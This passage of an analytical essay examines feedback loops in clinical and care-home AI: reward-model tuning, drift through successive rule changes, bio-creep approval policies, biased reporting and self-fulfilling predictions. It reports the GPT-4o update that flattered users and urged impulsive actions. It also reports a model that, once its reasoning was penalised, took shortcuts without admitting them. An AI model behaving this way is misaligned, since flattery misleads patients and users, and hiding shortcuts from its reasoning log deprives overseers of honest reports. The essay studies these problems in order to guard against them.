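*D* measures how far the tuned model's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for moving. The penalty is included because tuning too hard for a high score tends to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates. Neither formula contains a term for whether an answer is true or good for the patient, so truth affects the result only if the people comparing answers notice it and prefer it.

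### The GPT-4o withdrawal

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an invented example, a patient who feels well asks whether to stop taking a blood-pressure drug. A frank answer scores 3 on the main reward and 0 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 2 on each. If the main reward has 80 per cent of the weight and predicted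 ratings have the rest, the frank answer wins by 2.4 to 2.0. If the main reward has only 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 2.0 to 1.8, even though the main reward still favours the frank one.

Ratings were only one cause. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that several training changes combined to produce the problem and that ChatGPT's memory made it worse. OpenAI's usual evaluations missed it, and none specifically tested for sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in a trial comparison had liked it. That comparison was unlikely to reveal the problem because the model had learned to please users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight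 to long-term satisfaction.

Clinicians' ratings at Penda were also of little use for detecting harm. In 2024, users rated 31 per cent of AI Consult's replies, and 99.5 per cent of those ratings were positive. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which covers part of the same period, reports harmful advice in 7.8 per cent of the replies reviewed. The review included only the longest type of reply, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but there were too few negative ratings for Penda to find most of the harmful advice from them.

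The same review estimated that clinicians adopted 58 per cent of the harmful recommendations and only 22 per cent of the beneficial ones. The gap may reflect mistakes clinicians had already made rather than a preference for bad advice. When the researchers rechecked the cases with major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who kept that mistake would have seemed to adopt the model's advice. Such agreement is also pleasant, so ratings are unlikely to reveal the problem.

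Patients' approval can also be a misleading measure of good care. In the 2025 study, 7.9 per cent of patients given inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3 per cent of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A tool trained to keep patients satisfied might therefore learn to recommend unnecessary antibiotics.

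Penda avoided the worst of this risk because people read the ratings and decided what to change in the prompt, rather than an algorithm adjusting the tool to get more thumbs-up. The ratings were useful for this, since thumbs-down fell from about 13 per cent of ratings in the first two weeks of the second version, while Penda was still correcting the prompt, to between 4 and 7 per cent afterwards. Clinicians also rate advice about somebody else, so they have less reason than a ChatGPT user to reward flattery. A chatbot that talks directly to patients would be much closer to the GPT-4o case, especially if its developer trained it on their ratings.

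### When correction makes a log less truthful

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a hospital might want to log this text to learn why a tool gave certain advice. Training can make this record less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

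The hospital equivalent would be a tool that writes "the notes are long, so I will skip the allergy list". If a developer trains the model to avoid such sentences, the model may start reading the list, or it may still skip the list and leave the sentence out. Reviewers would see fewer admitted omissions either way.

This can't happen in the same way at a clinic that only edits prompts, because its corrections don't retrain the model. It also doesn't affect readings from a fall robot's sensors, because the robot's decision software doesn't write them. The percentages come from one model in one training run, so they don't predict the size of the effect elsewhere. Staff also write parts of the log, and they can respond to penalties too. If a hospital disciplines nurses who give "too busy" as their reason for an override, it should expect that reason to become rarer even if the ward stays just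 as busy.

A developer can reduce the problem by rewarding the model for the action without rewarding or penalizing its written reasoning. In the allergy example, the software can record whether the tool opened the allergy list, and a reviewer can compare that record with the explanation.

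## Drift through repeated revision

A care home can approve every change to a rule and still end up with one that nobody would have approved. This happens through drift, in which a system's behaviour, or the standards of the staff who judge it, gradually moves away from what the home originally accepted without anyone deciding on the whole change. Even careful people can cause drift, because each review usually covers only the latest revision. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the problem came from one release, but a home cannot fix drift that way because no single release caused it.

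### How small changes add up

Suppose a care home's robot must call for help whenever a resident falls. Over two years the home adds seven exceptions, each in response to a real complaint, and each exempts a tenth of the falls that the rule still covers.

| The robot does not call if... | Newly exempted, per 1,000 falls | Still covered |
|---|---|---|
| the resident is responsive and refuses | 100 | 900 |
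| a carer is already in the room | 90 | 810 |
| the resident gets up within a minute | 81 | 729 |
| the resident slid from a chair | 73 | 656 |
| the resident fell earlier that week without injury | 66 | 590 |
| something partly blocks the camera's view | 59 | 531 |
| the shift is changing and a carer will soon come round | 53 | 478 |

After seven exceptions, each exempting a tenth of the falls still covered, the rule now covers 48 per cent of falls (0.9⁷ = 0.478), although nobody proposed that the robot should ignore half of them. Each exception also looks smaller than the one before, and the last exempts about half as many falls as the first. Staff may even see progress in the log, because a robot that calls less often gives them fewer calls to override.

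Lower coverage can be justified, since a robot doesn't need to fetch a carer for a resident who already has one beside her. But the reasons for the exceptions get weaker further down the table, where the exceptions mostly spare staff an interruption. A committee that compares each proposal only with the last one it accepted could easily miss this.

Accuracy can decline in the same way. In a second invented example, a home allows the detection rate of its fall-detection software to drop by up to one percentage point with each new version, in return for fewer false alarms. If the first version detects 90 per cent of falls, the tenth replacement could detect only 80 per cent. If the home instead applied the same limit to the difference from the original, every version would have to detect at least 89 per cent.

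One-point losses are also very hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference), distinguishing 89 per cent from 90 takes almost 15,000 falls per version, if each version faces a separate set of falls. Distinguishing 80 per cent from 90 takes about 200. A home that compares only neighbouring versions is therefore more likely to miss a gradual decline than one that also compares versions further apart.

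### Bio-creep

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. A new drug may be accepted even if it is slightly worse than an existing one, for example because it is easier to take. If each new drug is compared with the most recently accepted one, the accepted drugs can get steadily worse. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) investigated whether medical software that learns from new data would decline in the same way.

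The study simulated software that sorts patients into sick and healthy, and tracked its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). A new version was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. The study tested six policies for deciding which versions to approve, running each simulation 50 times.

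In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measure that got worse alternating each time. Every step was acceptable, but any two consecutive steps left both measures 1.25 points lower. A manufacturer could propose such changes in good faith, for example by using fewer inputs to make a product simpler or cheaper. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end. Specificity was almost the same.

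| Policy | What it compares a new version with | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing; it keeps the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing; it approves everything | No better than chance | 71.1% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |
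| BABR | Every approved version, within an error budget that proven improvements enlarge | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the simulation of steady decline, the Reset policy lost about seven points over roughly nine approved revisions. Comparing each revision with the original prevented that loss but did badly in the other simulation because the original was mediocre, so software that had improved by ten points could lose half that gain and still pass. A fixed original limits how far a system can fall below its starting point, but it doesn't protect later improvements. BAC ("bad approval count") and BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") did well in both simulations because they required each new version to be acceptable compared with every version already approved.

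These two policies also control error across the whole series of tests. If a company submits 20 bad versions, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrongly approved, the chance that at least one is approved is 64 per cent. BAC treats the chance of error as a budget. In these simulations, it kept the expected number of bad approvals within any window of 15 rounds to 0.2 or less. Spread evenly over 15 tests, that budget would allow each test an error rate of about 1.3 per cent. When a test drops out of the window, its share returns to the budget.

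BABR is more lenient toward companies that make real progress, enlarging the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark. The increase depends on new benchmarks rather than approvals because a company could otherwise collect approvals by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

Strict policies delay good revisions as well as bad ones. When every proposal was 4 points better than the version in use, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75 per cent under BAC, 77 per cent under Reset and 79 per cent under blind approval. That loss of sensitivity seems modest in exchange for protection against decline, though patients would bear the consequences.

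More seriously, the guarantees assume that the patients and the data stay the same, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also points out. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of versions change frequently, BAC approved versions that looked better only when tested. It ended at 63 per cent sensitivity, while the unchanged original scored 77 per cent. They also found that no policy of this kind can limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the approvals in between to an automatic policy. On a ward, where patients, staff and treatments all change, the full review is probably more important than the automatic approvals.

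The simulations concern diagnosis, where every case has a right answer. For a care robot, the two measures might be how many falls it responds to and how many refusals it respects, and a series of trade-offs that each seem acceptable could reduce both. But someone would first have to decide which refusals the robot should have respected, and people's views on that can drift too.

### Staff standards that move with the machine

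When a fall robot is new, a carer may report every fall for which it fails to call for help. A year later, she is used to finding residents on the floor and reports only the falls that cause injuries. The home receives fewer reports because her standard for reporting has changed, but it may conclude that the robot has improved. The home wanted the robot to get prompt help for everyone who needed it, and her reports no longer measure that.

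The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers had found unexpected damage to the seals in the booster rockets after several earlier flights. Each safe return made it easier for them and their managers to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. Vaughan concluded that most of those involved had been following their organisation's rules, which helps explain why nobody inside it recognised how far the standard had moved. In the same way, each time ward staff respond late to a call and the resident turns out to be fine, such delays can come to seem more acceptable.

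In *Humanistic Meaning-Making and Behavioral Governance in AI-Mediated Nursing Care*, Hsieh (2026) proposes the term "AI-mediated behavioral drift" for gradual changes in nurses' professional behaviour that become normal after AI enters their work. The changes may affect what nurses pay attention to, how much they trust the system, what they document and when they ask for help. The concept is broader than automation bias because it covers workplace habits as well as individual decisions. For example, nurses might start looking at a risk score before they look at the patient, or copy an AI-written summary without adapting it. A workplace might also make it difficult to document disagreement with the AI, which would be especially damaging to later revisions because the log would contain less evidence that anything needed revising.

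Hsieh presents the term as provisional and gives no figures for how often such drift happens. The proposed indicators include how often nurses notice that an AI output conflicts with what they find at the bedside, but nobody has validated them yet. Hsieh also wants institutions to review these patterns without punishing individuals.

### Loss of skill

Staff who rely on a machine may also become less able to notice its mistakes. The best measurements come from colonoscopy, in which software can mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, before and after AI came into routine use. The rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent of colonoscopies. Other things may have changed over the same period, so Sánchez treats the result as an early signal. Venet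 Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no clear loss of skill after AI was withdrawn at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of colonoscopies before they had AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. Neither group's results changed significantly from the first period to the last after adjusting for differences between patients. A modest loss is still possible, since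 the plausible range for the experienced doctors' change over that time ran from 24 per cent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 per cent higher.

The two studies also measured skill at different times. The earlier one examined unassisted colonoscopies while the same doctors were using AI for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. The earlier study is more relevant to a hospital that plans to keep using AI, so the Norwegian result is only partly reassuring.

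Neither study concerns moral judgement. Judging whether a confused resident means no is very different from spotting a polyp, and staff may not lose that ability at all. If they do, those who have left such decisions to a robot for years will be worse at judging its next revision. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice to preserve independent reasoning. An institution could also use these sessions to learn what its staff would decide without the machine's suggestion, which it cannot learn from ordinary logs.

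### Telling drift from moral learning

Comparing every revision with a fixed reference guards against drift, but it can also block legitimate moral learning. Suppose the first fall robot called for help even when a competent resident said no, and the residents persuaded the home to add the exception for refusals. The new version looks worse than the original by the original's standard because it leaves more falls without a call. But the change isn't drift, because the home made it after learning that its first rule gave residents too little say. If the home treats that first rule as the standard of what is right, it will count every moral correction to the rule as an error.

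Regulators face a similar difficulty with the performance of medical software. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* calls this "the update problem". Authorising only locked systems limits how much patients can benefit, but authorising adaptive systems may expose patients to risks that develop later. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) adds that a model that never receives updates can endanger patients too. For example, in the bio-creep simulations, when the original software had learned from only 20 patients, it identified 57 per cent of the sick, while every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95 per cent.

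The most convincing reply to the objection is that the home should keep the rule's purpose fixed and let the rule change. The purpose of the fall rule might be to get help quickly to residents who need it, while letting those who can decide for themselves refuse it. The exception for refusals serves this purpose, but the exception for shift changes does not. A purpose as loose as "residents' wellbeing" could justify almost any exception, so the home should write down some cases that the purpose clearly settles. Sometimes values change and the purpose should change with them. The home should then decide that openly instead of changing the purpose through an eighth exception.

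Reviewing accumulated change also allows for learning. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) is non-binding guidance for manufacturers of devices the agency has already cleared. Under this guidance, even a "tweak" is a design change, and manufacturers should compare each modified device with the "original device", usually the version in the most recent clearance. If the cumulative effect could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer should apply for a new clearance. Otherwise it must document the changes. For changes planned in advance, the agency likewise requires a comparison with the version cleared "prior to changes made under the PCCP", the plan for those changes (quoted in RAPS, 2024).

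Under this system, the reference can change only when the FDA clears a new version, so somebody has to consider the accumulated change. The reference could still drift over a long series of clearances if each reviewer compared the new version only with the last one cleared.

A record of the reasons for each change makes such a review much easier. The exception for shift changes may date from a staff shortage that has since ended, but without a record, reviewers won't know that the reason for it no longer applies. Penda Health gave its reason for making alerts more tolerant of incomplete patient histories, so a later reviewer can check whether that reason still holds.

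A home can combine these replies into a practical test by setting out the original rule, the present rule, the purpose and the recorded reasons side by side, then asking people with the authority to approve the rule whether they would make the whole change in one step. Residents and people who have never worked with the robot should also take part, because the standards of long-serving staff may have shifted along with the rule. If the group would make the change for reasons that concern the residents, the home has probably learned something. If the group would refuse, or can defend the present rule only by saying that everyone is used to it, the rule has probably drifted.

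A group applying this test may reject a real moral improvement because it is unfamiliar, or approve a bad rule because everyone present shares the same prejudice. But even when the group is wrong, someone has still made a decision about the change as a whole.

### Measures that reveal drift

Rule coverage is the easiest measure to calculate. The home divides the number of falls for which the rule requires a call by the total number of falls. The robot has to log exempted falls too, because otherwise they are missing from the total and coverage stays at 100 per cent. Low coverage doesn't prove a fault, but it is a reason for staff to check a sample of exempted falls and see how many of those residents needed help. If a tenth did, the seven exceptions would leave residents without a call they needed in about 52 of every 1,000 falls. The average may also hide a larger drop in coverage for some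 groups of residents.

Staff who count exceptions should also record how often each one applies and when somebody last reviewed it. An exception deserves attention if the home added it for one resident but it now applies every day. For a tool built on a language model, staff can count the instructions in the prompt, but telling how often each one changes an answer is much harder.

Old cases can show how both the rule and staff judgements have changed. When a home first approves a rule, it can save perhaps 50 anonymised cases with the verdicts people gave at the time. Each year it applies the current rule to those cases and asks staff to judge them again without seeing the old verdicts.

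| Rule's result on the old cases | Staff verdicts on the old cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Little sign of drift |
| Changed | Unchanged | The rule has moved away from what staff think right |
| Unchanged | Changed | Staff standards have moved, and pressure to revise the rule may follow |
| Changed | Changed | The rule and the staff have moved, perhaps together |

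If staff and machine have changed together, ordinary feedback won't reveal it, because they still agree. A shift in the same direction among many staff is more informative than individual changes of mind, which the kidney experiments showed mean little. The home can then use the one-step test to judge whether the shift was drift or learning.

Comparisons over time are harder when the test cases change along with the software. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, all of them FDA scientists, propose measures that separate the two. Suppose the first version scores 0.6 on the first set of cases and the second version scores 0.8 on a new set. The software may have improved, or the new cases may be easier. Their measure of learning is

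learning = new version's score on the new cases − old version's score on the new cases

If the old version also scores 0.8 on the new cases, learning is zero and the apparent improvement came entirely from the change of cases. Retention is a weighted average of the new version's scores on all the earlier sets. In simulations with X-ray images, Burgon and colleagues froze most of a model so it could learn little from new patients. Its retention stayed fairly stable, but its performance on current patients gradually declined, so good results on old cases are not enough to show that a model still works well.

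The weights in the retention score make drift hard to detect. Each set of cases counts about 61 per cent as much as the next newer set, so by the tenth revision the original cases make up less than half of one per cent of the score. This is reasonable if those patients no longer resemble the current ones, but it would conceal a slow departure from what the institution first approved. The score on the original cases should therefore appear separately.

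There is little evidence on how well this kind of monitoring works. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 qualifying studies of clinical AI after its development, few of which involved direct monitoring of a live system. Institutions could act on monitoring more easily when they had linked it to a way of correcting problems. For the fall robot, the home could decide in advance to review the whole rule as soon as coverage dropped below 80 per cent. In the example with seven exceptions, that review would have come after the third exception.

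## How feedback can entrench bias

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 falls in a care home involve residents who speak little of the staff's language. If the fall robot's rule covers 45 per cent of these residents' falls and 90 per cent of everyone else's, overall coverage is 81 per cent. A home that reviews the rule only when overall coverage drops below 80 per cent would not review it.

Entrenched bias is an unfair difference between groups that the feedback loop preserves or enlarges. It can arise in four ways. Staff may report the system's mistakes more often for some patients than for others, or override it more readily for some. The hospital may learn outcomes only for the patients the system selected. A prediction may also change the outcome that people later use to judge it. The last two can occur even if every nurse and doctor is fair.

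### Two wards with the same robot

Suppose two hospital wards use the same fall robot. Each ward has 1,000 falls a year, and the robot wrongly withholds a call for help in 50 of them. Staff report 30 of these errors in Ward A and 10 in Ward B. The hospital revises a ward's rule once it has 20 reports from that ward, so it revises the rule only in Ward A, where errors then drop to 10 a year.

| | Errors before | Reports before | Errors after | Reports after |
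|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 50 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| Ward B | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 | 16 |

Reports fall by 60 per cent but errors by only 40 per cent, so the hospital overestimates its success. The wards used to be equally dangerous, but now Ward B has five times as many errors as Ward A. Using the same threshold of 20 reports for both wards treats them unequally, because 34 errors are enough to trigger a revision in Ward A, while Ward B needs 100.

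In this example, bias can arise without anyone being prejudiced. Ward B may be short of nurses, or rely on agency staff who don't know how to file a report. If Ward B also has more patients from an ethnic minority, these staffing problems will affect that group more than others.

The evidence on unequal reporting concerns patient harm in general, not the ethical rules in machines. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Racial bias can affect how patient safety events are reported* describes a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that compared staff reports with automated detection. Black patients experienced more safety events, but only automated detection revealed the difference. *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* cites earlier research in which staff were significantly more likely to report harm and near misses for White patients than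 for Black patients. *Race Differences in Reported Harmful Patient Safety Events* found that White patients were over-represented in one health system's voluntary reports, though the pattern varied between its hospitals.

Reporting gaps differ between hospitals. *Observed Versus Expected Distribution of Patient Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity* examined obstetrics and gynaecology at one academic hospital. Staff filed fewer reports than expected for Asian patients, but the cases that the department's safety committee reviewed showed no significant racial difference. A hospital therefore has to measure its own reporting rather than borrow a correction factor from elsewhere.

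Reports can also be unfair to the staff they describe. Burton, Flores and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Bias in Patient Safety Reporting Systems*, analysed 401 reports about physicians. Women and members of ethnic minorities were more likely than their male and White colleagues to be reported for minor communication problems. If a hospital gave less weight to overrides by doctors who attract complaints, it would be discounting some doctors' judgment partly because of their gender or ethnicity.

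### Overrides by patient group

Suppose carers cancel the robot's calls more often for residents with dementia than for others with the same need. An algorithm trained on those overrides may learn to call less often for residents with dementia. Researchers have looked for such differences in clinical alerts, and the results are fairly reassuring about staff but less so about the alerts.

The largest study, *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026), covers 2.85 million primary care alerts at a New York health system. Clinicians acted on about 15 per cent of them. Before adjustment, they acted slightly less often for Black patients than for White patients, but that difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for which alert had fired and which clinician saw it. A small difference between women and men remained in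 part of the analysis.

The types of alert that patients received varied much more. After adjustment for illness and type of visit, the ratio of medication alerts to preventive-care alerts was 55 per cent lower for Black patients than for White patients, and 62 per cent lower for Hispanic patients. Patients with higher social vulnerability scores were less likely to trigger alerts about social needs. Some of these differences may be appropriate, since patients take different drugs and need different tests. Viswanadham and colleagues couldn't establish how much of the variation was appropriate, and some of their more elaborate estimates seem unstable. If an alert never fires for a patient who needs it, staff have nothing to override, so a review of overrides will miss the problem.

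Evidence from smaller studies is less certain. In *Medication risk management and health equity in New Zealand general practice*, clinicians' responses to alerts were associated with the patient's gender but not significantly with ethnicity, although the study may have been too small to detect an ethnic difference. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 36 per cent of the alerts for women and 40 per cent of those for men, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two of the alerts concerned Black patients and seven concerned Asian patients, so the study provides almost no evidence about how clinicians treat either group.

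Differences in override rates can also have causes other than bias. In the same study, emergency clinicians overrode 4 per cent of the alerts and rheumatologists 57 per cent. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that emergency department doctors overrode 57 per cent of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69 per cent for the least ill. Clinicians may therefore override alerts at different rates for two groups of patients because the groups visit different departments or differ in how ill they are.

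Adjusting for these factors can hide unfairness too. If patients from one group mostly see overworked clinicians who dismiss everything, adjusting for the clinician makes the gap between groups disappear, even though these patients still get worse care. The adjusted figure shows whether the same clinician treats similar patients differently. A hospital should look at the unadjusted figure as well.

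### Audits that follow past findings

A hospital has selective labels when an earlier decision determines which outcomes it sees. For example, if it tests only the patients a model flags, it never learns how many of the others had the disease. Staff decisions have the same effect. *A Scoping Review of Racial Bias Mechanisms and Mitigation Frameworks* cites research in which patients of different races had laboratory tests at different rates, so software had less complete data to learn from for some groups.

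*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically how selective labels can mislead a system that keeps learning. Its example is software that decides where to send police, using records of where they found crime before. The paper models the software as an urn containing red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day somebody draws a ball, sends an officer to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, somebody adds another ball of the same colour.

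Let *n*(A) and *n*(B) be the numbers of balls, and *λ*(A) and *λ*(B) the chances of finding a crime on a visit. When a new ball goes in, the probability that it is red is

*λ*(A) *n*(A) / (*λ*(A) *n*(A) + *λ*(B) *n*(B))

An accurate comparison of the two areas would use only their crime rates, *λ*(A) / (*λ*(A) + *λ*(B)). The ball counts distort the comparison because they reflect where officers have already been. If the rates are 10 per cent in one area and 11 per cent in the other, the system eventually sends every officer to the area with the higher rate. If the rates are equal, the split of officers between the areas settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls.

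A hospital could make the same mistake with safety audits. Suppose it sends each audit to Ward A or Ward B in proportion to the problems already on file there. As in the two-ward example before any revision, the wards are equally dangerous, but Ward A starts with 30 reports and Ward B with 10. Under the urn model, Ward A's long-run share of the audits averages 75 per cent and will usually end up between about 60 and 87 per cent. The hospital could run thousands of audits without learning that the wards are equally dangerous.

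Ensign and colleagues correct this with a second draw. After a crime is found, somebody draws another ball, and the new ball goes in only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. With *n* balls in total, the chances of adding each colour are then

red: (*n*(A)/*n*) × *λ*(A) × (*n*(B)/*n*)

black: (*n*(B)/*n*) × *λ*(B) × (*n*(A)/*n*)

The ball counts now affect both colours equally, so new balls arrive in proportion to the crime rates. Suppose a hospital sends 75 of 100 audits to Ward A and 25 to Ward B, and each audit has a 20 per cent chance of finding a problem. On average, the auditors find 15 problems in A and 5 in B, and the correction keeps a quarter of the findings from A and three quarters of those from B, or 3.75 from each. The hospital still fixes all 20 problems and discards findings only when deciding where to audit next.

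In simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, a fair split between the two areas with the most recorded crime would have sent 57 per cent of police to the busier one. The uncorrected urn model sent 100 per cent there, while the corrected model came close to the fair split. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the uncorrected model's error but did not eliminate it. Ensign and colleagues assumed that residents' reports matched the true crime rates, and they warn that their correction may fail otherwise. Hospital reports may well not match the true error rates. In the two-ward example, a steady flow of skewed staff reports would shift audits back towards Ward A even with the correction.

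### Retraining on outcomes the model influenced

A model that predicts death can alter the records it later learns from. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical case of a patient who would have survived with treatment. The model wrongly predicts death, the doctor trusts it and gives comfort care instead, and the patient dies. The record now shows a correct prediction, and the next version of the model learns from it.

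A simulation of this feedback used the records of 31,269 intensive care patients, about a tenth of whom had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the simulation changed the patient's outcome to a death before retraining the model. At first, the model wrongly predicted death for 20 per cent of survivors. When clinicians trusted it completely, that rate kept rising with repeated updates. In a simple version of the model, the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, barely changed. The model still ranked patients in much the same order but classed more of them as dying, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

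Regular updates made the model much better than an unchanged one when there was no feedback loop, but worse when there was. Retraining on only the past year's records can help a model adapt to new conditions, but here it was one of the worst strategies because it left out the older, unaffected records. False predictions rose more slowly when clinicians were more sceptical. Adam and colleagues describe the simulation as a worst case, and it surely is, since many patients survive a mistaken prediction.

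A model that works well can also distort the data used to retrain it. If a warning leads staff to save a patient, the record shows dangerous signs followed by survival, and the next version may learn that those signs are harmless. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated this with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one test, only one correct warning in 20 prevented a death. With the model set to catch 90 per cent of deaths, the share of survivors it correctly predicted would live fell from 44 to 27 per cent after a single retraining. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

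Using one model can make another perform worse. Vaid and colleagues simulated a tool that prevented kidney injuries and some of the deaths that would have followed, which made a later model for predicting death less accurate. In a version of the study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023, a mortality model lost between 9 and 39 per cent of its specificity after retraining, according to HealthDay (2023).

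The effect may be smaller in practice. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, a tool that has warned staff about deteriorating patients at a Toronto hospital since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then simulated retraining under a range of conditions. In the scenario closest to their observations, where one in ten correct alerts saved a patient, they estimate that the contaminated data would lower the AUC by less than 2 per cent at each retraining, although the losses would add up. This estimate seems a better guide for a typical hospital than the worst-case simulation, but it comes from a single tool.

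None of these three studies was designed to compare groups of patients, but the mechanism could affect some groups more than others. If a model's first false predictions of death are mostly about disabled patients, most of the altered records will be theirs too, and each retraining could widen the gap between them and other patients.

### Accurate predictions that harm

Bias can persist even if nobody retrains the model. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the longest survival predicted by a model. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the shortest predicted survival, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond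 better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients it helped most.

An invented example shows how the model's accuracy hides this. Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. With radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. Without it, 60 of those with slow-growing tumours still survive, but only 20 of those with fast-growing ones do. Under the new policy, 20 more patients therefore die within six months. Yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

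A model's AUC can fall because using the model helps patients. If staff use it to find patients at high risk and save many of them, its predictions of death come true less often. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simplified setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and everyone previously got the same treatment.

| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
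|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

They also consider calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40 per cent chance of survival, 40 per cent survive. They prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either treatment did not change or the change made no difference to outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the model would predict 40 per cent survival for fast-growing tumours, and the actual figure would fall to 20 per cent. That mismatch is a useful warning, but a team that mistook it for a technical fault and retrained the model would get one that correctly predicted 20 per cent and seemed to justify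 withholding the treatment.

Feedback can perpetuate older unfairness. If a hospital has given one group poor care, an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for that group, and staff who reserve treatment for patients with a good outlook will then treat the group even less. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital denies ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10 per cent, including some who have had stem cell transplants. The machine might improve enough to save them, but the hospital wouldn't find out because it no longer offers it to them.

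Philosophers and doctors have long discussed the same problem in the care of coma patients. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) describe how a doctor may predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support, after which the patient dies. Even if the prediction was wrong, the death appears to confirm it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that learning suffers even when the patient would have died anyway, because the prediction still changed how the patient died.

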